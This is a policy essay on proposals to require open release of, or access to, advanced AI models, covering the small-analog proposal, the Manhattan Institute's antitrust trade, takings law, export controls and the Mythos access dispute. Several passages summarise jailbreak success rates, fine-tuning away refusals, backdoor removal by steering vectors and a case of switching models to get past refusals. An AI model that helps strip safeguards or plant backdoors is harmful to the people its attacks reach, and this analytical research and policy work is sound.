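# Requiring open access to advanced AI models, and whether safeguards should come first

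## Model weights, kinds of access and kinds of legal duty

Open release of an AI model means publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some developers do this, while others keep the weights private and sell use of the model over the internet. Most of the public dispute is about whether governments should restrict open release. A newer and much smaller group of proposals would have governments require developers of advanced models either to release them openly or to let others use them without publishing the weights. These proposals raise the question of whether the duty should apply immediately or only after safeguards are in place. A safeguard here is any measure that reduces the harm a model can do, whether it is built into the model, applied by the service that hosts it, or taken elsewhere in society, such as patching software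 or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

*AI openness*, a commentary on the OECD's website about its primer for policymakers, reports that more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which other firms build products) on the market in 2025 had downloadable weights. The strongest models, however, have mostly stayed closed.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by at each layer. The developer starts with random weights, adjusts them using a very large amount of text until the model predicts well, and saves them as a set of files. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in summer 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights,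 also called parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk.

Running a model of that size is harder than storing it, since it takes at least a server full of specialised chips. In practice "anyone" means firms, universities, governments and well-funded criminals. Smaller models follow, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. (The frontier is the highest general capability reached at a given time.)

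With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send text and receive replies, and the provider can read the traffic, block some requests, ban users or shut the model down. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing models, explains that all of these powers depend on control of the servers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines, outside the provider's control. They can adapt it to a task, send no data back to the developer, and keep using a version that no company can alter or retire. Access to the weights also helps safety researchers, because some of their work requires examining the weights directly.

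A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but holders of the weights can often undo this with further training. The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, points out that holders of the weights can also probe an open model for weaknesses that similar closed models share (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Publication is irreversible because the developer cannot reach the copies. GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites from which people download models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But it does not stop a motivated person who kept a copy or finds one hosted elsewhere. A provider that discovers a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people install it. In 2026,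 Stanford HAI reports, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make the American company Anthropic take two of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

### From hosted access to full open source

Openness comes in degrees. The table gives the four that matter most for the legal proposals, each with a model as an example.

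| Form of access | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the provider's servers, open to customers generally | Monitor, limit or end the use | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Vetted access | The same, for approved organisations only | The same, and choose each user | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | The weights; training data and code may stay private | Offer new versions, but not recall old ones | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
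| Full open source | Weights, training data and code, free to use and change | Offer new versions, but not recall old ones | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |

Vetted access admits fewer people than ordinary hosted access, but it can give them stronger capabilities. Anthropic chose it in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks without human help. The company gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* says a few hundred organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and objects that nobody drawing up a list can predict who will be attacked next.

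Some providers let customers train a hosted model further without handing over the weights. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Some developers publish weights under a licence that limits use, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, as unrestricted.

Open weights are further from full open source than the everyday use of "open" suggests. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls a model with published weights and private training data "open distribution", because outsiders can run it but cannot find out what went into it or reproduce it. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), operational control and records,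 and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open regardless of the others. A statute requiring "openness" would therefore have to name the component that must be open, and the proposals for a duty mostly name the weights.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and marginal risk

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on several thousand medical notes until it drafts new ones in the hospital's style. A criminal can also fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing them.

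Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a company could give a strong hosted model a million mathematics problems and train its own model on the worked answers. The company's model would gain some of the hosted model's skill without the company ever having access to the hosted model's weights. Keeping weights private therefore slows the spread of a capability but doesn't fully prevent it. Which skills transfer depends on the answers the company collected, and skills outside that set may transfer weakly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's results in a joint British and American government test, where the model was much worse than the leading American models at attacking software.

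Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, or put as a subtraction, the risk with the release minus the risk without it. The answer depends on what one subtracts. Take GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts using simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Measured against those closed models, GLM-5.3 adds a good deal to what an attacker can do. Measured against its predecessor GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download, it adds only the improvement from one version to the next. (Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the first comparison.)

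Small increases in risk can also add up. If every release raised the risk by 10 per cent over the last, each might look acceptable on its own, but seven would nearly double the original risk. *AI openness* calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises governments not to use marginal assessments alone. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive releases.

### Five things a government can do about open release

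A government can forbid open release, test models before or after it, permit it, promote it, or require it. The last three are easy to confuse, and much of the writing in favor of "open AI" supports permitting or promoting open release but doesn't address requiring it.

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids open release in general. Both have narrower powers, and the order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows that the US can use its powers against a particular model. According to Stanford HAI, in August 2026 the US administration was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had signed an open letter against "premature restrictions".

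The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, whether or not the weights are published. The American position is less clear. Stanford HAI says the administration requires advance notice of new models, while The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the White House framework as a voluntary review of certain closed models that reportedly excludes open ones so far. The US government does test open-weight models once they are public, which can warn defenders but is too late to prevent the weights from being released. For example, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

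Developers may release open models unless a law says otherwise. The EU also lightens some of its rules for models whose weights, architecture and information on data use are public. Nobel and colleagues criticise this standard as too lax because a developer can meet it without opening its datasets. The United States promotes open models through policy rather than binding law. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages them and, according to Nobel and colleagues, treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

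As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to impose a general duty on private developers to publish the weights of their models. A narrower duty, written into a research grant or a public contract, may well exist somewhere. Requiring publication is sometimes hard to distinguish from promoting it, because a government can make publication a condition of some legal benefit. The EU's AI Act does roughly this with its lighter rules for models with published weights. But a developer that keeps its weights private loses only that relief and can still sell its model, so the rule works as encouragement.

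Proposals differ in what they would require developers to provide. Some would require them to publish the model's weights, which is a release duty. Others would impose an access duty, requiring developers to let others use the model on stated terms, perhaps at a regulated price or for approved researchers. Under an access duty, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can still monitor users and cut them off.

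These duties also differ in when they fall due. With a calendar trigger, the duty falls due after a fixed time, such as twelve months after the model first goes on sale, regardless of what happens in between. With a condition trigger, it falls due once a stated test is passed or a stated safeguard is in place, which could happen soon, much later or not at all.

### The present distance between open and closed models

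How much a release duty would change depends partly on how far open-weight models already trail closed ones, which recent estimates put at about three to seven months. On general capability, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 figure was about three months. The gap looks wider on cyber capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025, but it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Closed models have also advanced. *AI models crack AISI's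 hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened network simulated by AISI in every completed run. For the most recent estimate on general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached them. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, because a lag measured this way grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. All these figures may be too low, since *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train towards,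 suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

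## The case for requiring open release

No law obliges a developer that has published one model's weights to publish the next. A hospital or start-up that builds on an open-weight model therefore depends on a business decision it has no say in. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes the Chinese releases to five factors, including low training costs, the pursuit of prestige and a drive to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. Any of these could weaken. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, used to keep its models closed but then began releasing the weights of some flagship models. It could switch back. In the United States, Anthropic had never released an open-weight model as of July 2026, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

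The larger worry is that if advanced AI becomes as basic to the economy as electricity or the railways, the few companies that hold the best models will decide who may use them and for what. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists must join one of a handful of private laboratories to do leading work. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. When OpenAI changed how outside programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced a costly move. A firm running its own copy of the weights could have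 kept the old version.

Open release also makes models easier to inspect. Users of a hosted model see only its replies, and the provider sets the terms for testing it. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists complained that leading companies' terms of service barred safety research and exposed researchers to bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter that March asking for legal protection. Anyone who has a model's weights can test it without asking the provider for permission. Landay of Stanford HAI says, though, that published weights let people answer "Can I run this?" but not "Can I trust this?", because the training data stay private.

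Most people who make these arguments don't call for a duty to release models openly. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, uses the inspection argument only to oppose restrictions, and Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" with its own computing power. But Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. Public money can pay for open models, but not for the strongest ones if the companies that own them refuse to sell. This is probably the best reason to prefer a duty to a subsidy.

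### A duty to publish small "analog" models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a much smaller related model, which outsiders could study as a stand-in. The frontier model itself could stay closed. All four authors worked at the AI company Martian.

The proposal uses the definition of a frontier model from existing frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, which rely on thresholds of computing power, size or extent of use. The analog must have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters. It must share the same or a closely matching architecture, the same training data and the same training objectives, and the laboratory must finish it by distillation from the frontier model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters,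 the analog would have 14 to 140 billion. The range is wide so that readers cannot work out the frontier model's exact size from the analog. An analog with 14 billion parameters could come from a model with anywhere from 280 billion to 2.8 trillion.

Publication is due one to three months after the frontier model is deployed. The laboratory must publish the weights, a document describing the model and its intended research use, a general description of the training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The licence must be permissive, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Upadhyay and colleagues would also let laboratories forbid military or surveillance use, but this would require a different licence, because neither of those forbids it.

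Before release, the laboratory must check that the analog does not help anyone extract the frontier model's capabilities, develop jailbreaks or cause other harm. Release otherwise depends only on the date, so this check can conflict with the deadline. The proposal allows a delay of at most three months and has no rule for an analog that still fails the check after that. The laboratory would then either have to publish a model it believes to be unsafe or be allowed more time, which would let laboratories postpone publication by reporting problems.

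Compliance would be voluntary, or encouraged by incentives, in the first year and mandatory from the second. Laboratories would file reports, and national AI safety institutes could audit them. Penalties would include fines, public notices of non-compliance and a temporary suspension of future releases. The audits matter because only someone with access to the closed model can tell whether the analog is a faithful copy of it or a tidier model trained on cleaner data.

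Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759 in direct expenses: $70,053 for training from scratch, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training, and $1,813 for three years of hosting. They estimate this is about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model, and allow for 0.2 per cent once staff costs are included.

The estimate looks much too low if the laboratory has to obey the clause on identical training data. It assumes 5,700 hours on a single graphics processor. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 gives 1.46 million such hours for the version with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At the proposal's hourly price, that would cost roughly $18 million. The burden would still be modest, because a laboratory would pay less than the list price and could reuse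 its data and software, and Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. But $18 million is nearly a fifth of the roughly $100 million training budget that the 0.1 per cent figure implies. The proposal depends on the analog resembling its parent, and a cheaper analog trained on a small sample of the data would resemble it less.

### From small models to frontier models

The duty would improve safety only if findings on the analog also hold for the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two sets of experiments with steering vectors. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that is associated with a behaviour such as refusing a request. Adding the vector to the activations makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes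 the behaviour less likely.

A vector from one model does not fit another directly, since the two may have lists of different lengths. In the first set, Oozeer, who is also an author of the analog proposal, and colleagues trained a small neural network to translate activations from one model to the other. They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A vector found in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly eliminated the behaviour there. After translation, it cut the rate at which the trigger worked from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Vectors made directly in the larger models did better by no more than two percentage points. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, translated vectors usually performed within 5 to 10 per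 cent of those made directly in the target model.

In the second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues used a simpler translation. They took the lists of numbers that represent 100,000 random tokens in each model and used least squares to find the matrix A that best converts the small model's lists into the large model's. Multiplying a steering vector from the small model by A gives a vector for the large one. Seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much as that model's own vectors did, at every strength tested. The two sets of experiments cost less than $80 in computing time.

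The table compares the step up in size in each experiment with the step the proposal would require.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Step up in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removal, same family | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3 times |
| Backdoor removal, different family | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | 6 times |
| Seven steering vectors | Llama, 1 or 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 8 or about 3 times |
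| Reducing toxic text | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 2 times |
| Analog duty | 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parent | Frontier model | 20 to 200 times |

None of the experiments reaches even the smallest step in the proposal. Kimi K3 is also about 350 times larger than the largest recipient, which has 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found similar token representations in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but this is evidence about internal geometry, and they did not steer the behaviour of a model that large.

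Upadhyay and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect the pattern to continue. Networks trained on similar data appear to develop similar internal representations as they grow, and many capabilities improve smoothly with size. An analog trained on its parent's data should also resemble it more than a Qwen model resembles a Llama one, so the experiments may in one respect understate what is possible. But a capability that improves smoothly with size may still be absent in a small model. If a frontier model can plan and carry out a complete cyberattack while its analog fails at the first step, researchers can't use the analog to study that behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours unique to frontier-scale models might not appear in analogs and that research on transfer is still young.

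They also cite OpenAI's work on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and report that GPT-4 kept over 90 per cent of its performance when GPT-2 supplied its training labels. In its own summary, OpenAI makes the more modest claim that GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

A less discussed practical difficulty is that both translation methods need numbers from inside the larger model. An outside researcher could find a useful vector in the analog, but only the laboratory could translate it and test it on the frontier model. The proposal does not require the laboratory to do either. Outsiders could develop methods and point to likely faults, but they could not check whether the model the public uses has a backdoor.

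The experiments support a limited claim, that some interventions carry over between small models at low cost. This is enough to justify the voluntary first year, especially if laboratories report whether outside findings worked on the parent model, but it seems to be weak support for a permanent duty.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

The second proposal asks for much stronger models and offers the laboratories something in return. It comes from *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. Laboratories want legal protection so that they can cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. Those that claimed the protection would promise to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular,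 predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent evaluation of its risks.

This release duty is conditional, since a laboratory must publish only if it claims the protection. The schedule resembles a calendar trigger and the evaluation is a condition trigger, so safeguards come before openness for each model.

The memo's main argument is that businesses turn to Chinese models because American open releases are "voluntary and one-off", which makes them impossible to plan around. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of the Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 per cent of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service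 that passes developers' requests to many different models. In July, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model when the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help with an intrusion.

Gupta and his co-authors attribute this success largely to price. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. They also consider the Chinese models less secure. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, which suggests that open weights need not make a model easy to hijack. Resistance to hijacking would protect a business whose AI agent reads a hostile web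 page, but would do little against a person who downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing.

The clause on capability is the hardest to satisfy. A released model must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to a laboratory's intellectual property. According to the memo, the range of models that meet all three conditions exists but is narrow. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed frontier. A laboratory that published its models a year after launch would therefore meet a release schedule but still offer a weaker model than Kimi. To compete on general capability, it would have to publish a model about as good as its own best from three months earlier.

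Requiring independent evaluation is also easier than providing it. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, set out evaluation practices suited to models that anyone can modify, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all the criteria in the comparison, and most met none. The US government's review of closed models is no ready substitute, since it apparently excludes open ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for including them, and addresses the objection that such reviews are pointless because users can sometimes remove a model's safety controls in minutes. Under the Manhattan Institute's trade, an evaluator would therefore have to test the model with its refusals removed, since some users will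 run it that way and a pass on the laboratory's original version would mean little.

Whether laboratories would accept the trade depends on how much they need an antitrust exemption. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat price fixing and the division of markets as automatically illegal, and judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, according to Lawfare. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that cooperation on safety needs an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration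 on safety. In a 2014 policy statement, the two agencies had already reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats.

If these officials are right, the government would be asking for valuable models in exchange for a permission that laboratories already have. The 2014 statement leaves more doubt about whether laboratories may agree on the pace of development, output or the timing of releases, and the companies appear to want permission for those agreements. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Senators have already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Laboratories might accept regular releases in exchange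 for an exemption that broad. But it would also let a few large companies jointly decide how fast the technology advances, so people who favor release because they fear concentration would have reason to reject it.

### Lost incentives and easier copying

A company that must give away its product has less reason to spend billions on making it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free models threaten investment only if customers find them good enough to switch, in which case the frontier models were not worth their price. This reply works well when the free models come from other developers. It works less well when the law requires a company to publish its own weights, because the company then loses customers as a result of the law rather than competition, and it can foresee this before it invests.

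Brookings cites MIT and Georgia Tech research that found closed models take about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings interprets these figures as a sign that customers are locked in. The figures also suggest that the industry can withstand competition from free substitutes a few months behind the frontier. These interpretations may both be right, but the figures don't show what would happen if the free substitute were a company's own recent model. Compulsory patent licences offer some indirect evidence on that question.

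Upadhyay and colleagues expect no serious loss from analogs, which they would keep too weak to compete. They say Meta, which began publishing its Llama models in 2023, reported no measurable damage to its paid service. But Meta earned its money from advertising and published Llama by choice, so its experience is a poor guide to a company that depends on subscriptions and is forced to publish. The investment objection is therefore weak against a duty to release analogs, but considerably stronger against a release schedule fast enough to beat Chinese models.

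A related worry is that published weights make a model easier to copy. Distilling a hosted model takes millions of requests, which the provider can notice and block. With published weights, a rival can generate as many outputs as it likes on its own machines and study the model's internals too. Nobel and colleagues warn that adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July that distillation lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He added that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

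That qualification helps supporters of a duty to release. If determined rivals can already come within months of closed models by distilling them, publishing a model of about that age gives them less than it first appears. It would still spare them from having to evade detection, and it would also help rivals who lack the skill to distil. The Manhattan Institute reports that fear of distillation is one reason American laboratories keep even their older models closed. The memo's response is to pair scheduled releases of older models with cooperation against theft to protect the newest ones. An analog poses a smaller version of the same problem because it is a distilled copy, so the security check before release would have to establish how much of the parent model a rival could recover from it.

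### Trade secrets, takings and export controls

A company's unpublished model weights are probably a trade secret under American law, because the company takes care to hide them and part of their value comes from competitors not having them. Publishing them would permanently end that secrecy. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

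Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to register pesticides for sale, and it objected when the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to evaluate competitors' applications. The Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably expect it, and the government had to compensate the company for breaking that guarantee. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway in return for the right to sell, so the Court found no taking of those data. It also found no taking of data submitted before 1972, when the government had made no such guarantee.

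A release duty that applied only to future models, and that developers knew about before training began, would seem to fit *Monsanto*'s ruling for the period after 1978. But the Court later read that case narrowly. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a scheme that made growers hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court held that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides as Monsanto did, is not a special benefit that the government may grant in return for property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients, even though the tobacco companies knew the terms.

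Much may therefore depend on whether a court sees an advanced model as a dangerous product, like a pesticide, or an ordinary one, like raisins. If supporters of a duty to release models show that the models are dangerous, they make it easier to justify attaching conditions to their sale but harder to justify publishing them.

The Manhattan Institute's trade looks safer on this point, because a laboratory would knowingly give up its secret in return for a benefit it had asked for and could do without. The analog duty is a less clear case. Upadhyay and colleagues say that it would not force laboratories to reveal their optimisers, infrastructure or detailed data, but a court might still find trade secrets in a model distilled from a secret one. A successful claim would not necessarily defeat either law, since the usual remedy for a taking is compensation, but compensation for a frontier model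 could run to billions of dollars.

Export controls conflict more directly with a release duty. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a Commerce Department order dated 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to have a licence before exporting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. A company under such an order could not publish its model's weights without making them available to every foreign person with an internet connection. If a release duty fell due while the order was in force, the company would have to break one rule or the other.

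In the United States, Upadhyay and colleagues would enforce their proposed duty to release models openly partly through the Export Control Reform Act. This is an odd choice because the act exists to restrict transfers and gives no obvious power to compel publication. Congress could resolve the conflict by suspending the duty for any model that needs an export licence. But the Commerce Department could then stop a release by requiring a licence, which would undermine the duty's purpose of making releases dependable.

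### Weights without computing power

The last objection is that open release may not prevent the concentration of power. In a post in August, Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power and blamed scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers spend more on building them. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that open weights are somewhat better but merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity and chips. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, but supporters of openness also provide evidence for this objection. Brookings, which wants more openness, reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Venzke (2024), who opposed restrictions on open models, warned in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that concentration elsewhere may cancel out the competition they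 create.

A duty to release model weights could even help large companies. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling services around them, so that users come to depend on the seller's cloud instead of its model. An American company with its own data centres could comply with the duty and profit in the same way, but a smaller laboratory that earns its income from the model alone could not.

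Supporters can reply that a customer of a closed model must accept the owner's terms, while a customer of an open-weight model can switch hosts if the first one raises its prices or bans them. The Manhattan Institute names Together AI and Fireworks as specialist hosts that compete with Amazon and Microsoft. Even with three dominant cloud companies, the customer has more choices than with one owner. But this freedom extends only to using existing models. Building the next frontier model takes a large amount of computing power, which publishing weights does not provide, so Konwinski's commons would need its own supply.

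The computing objection has less force against a duty to release an analog. At one byte per parameter, an analog with 14 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and can run on a single good consumer graphics card, so universities and small firms could use it without renting computing power from a large cloud company. This would give them a research tool, but the companies that own the frontier models would keep the capabilities that raised concerns about concentration.

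## The case for requiring access without releasing weights

A duty to provide access would open frontier models to outside users, which a duty to publish small analogs would not do. The argument for the access duty is that most people who need an advanced model need its answers and have no use for its weights. A bank can look for flaws in its payment software through a connection to the provider's servers. A start-up can run a coding tool the same way, as long as the provider accepts it as a customer, charges a fair price and doesn't cut it off without good reason.

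Because the weights stay private, the provider keeps its trade secret and its income, and can still monitor users and cut them off. But it can also use that power to favour its own products or partners, so a duty to provide access has to limit the power without removing it.

### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners it named were mostly large American technology companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. Cyprus Mail reported that other American banks soon said they had access too, while European banks were still waiting.

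On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to The Indian Express' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Eight days later Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, told Reuters that the European Commission and European governments should make "an official request" to Anthropic or, better, to the United States (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). He was concerned that without the model, banks could not test which of their weaknesses it could find.

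By then the main obstacle seems to have been the US government. The White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, which covers a meeting of euro-area finance ministers on 4 May. The administration feared misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for more users did not yet exist. Some European regulators were also cautious. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned that immediate, broad access could overwhelm banks' security incident teams.

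The Commission sought access for public bodies too. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU. Within days Anthropic agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to negotiate terms for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

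The US export-control order against two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, followed on 12 June. Anthropic had built Fable 5 for the general public. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

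Access to the models was restored in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them proactively. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

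None of these European officials proposed a law that would oblige Anthropic to serve banks. The Next Web wrote that the Bundesbank wanted the EU to "demand" access, but Theurer's word was "request". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, came closest to a binding demand. He said that the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers in August, IAPP reported. Those powers let the regulator evaluate a model but don't give banks access to scan their own software.

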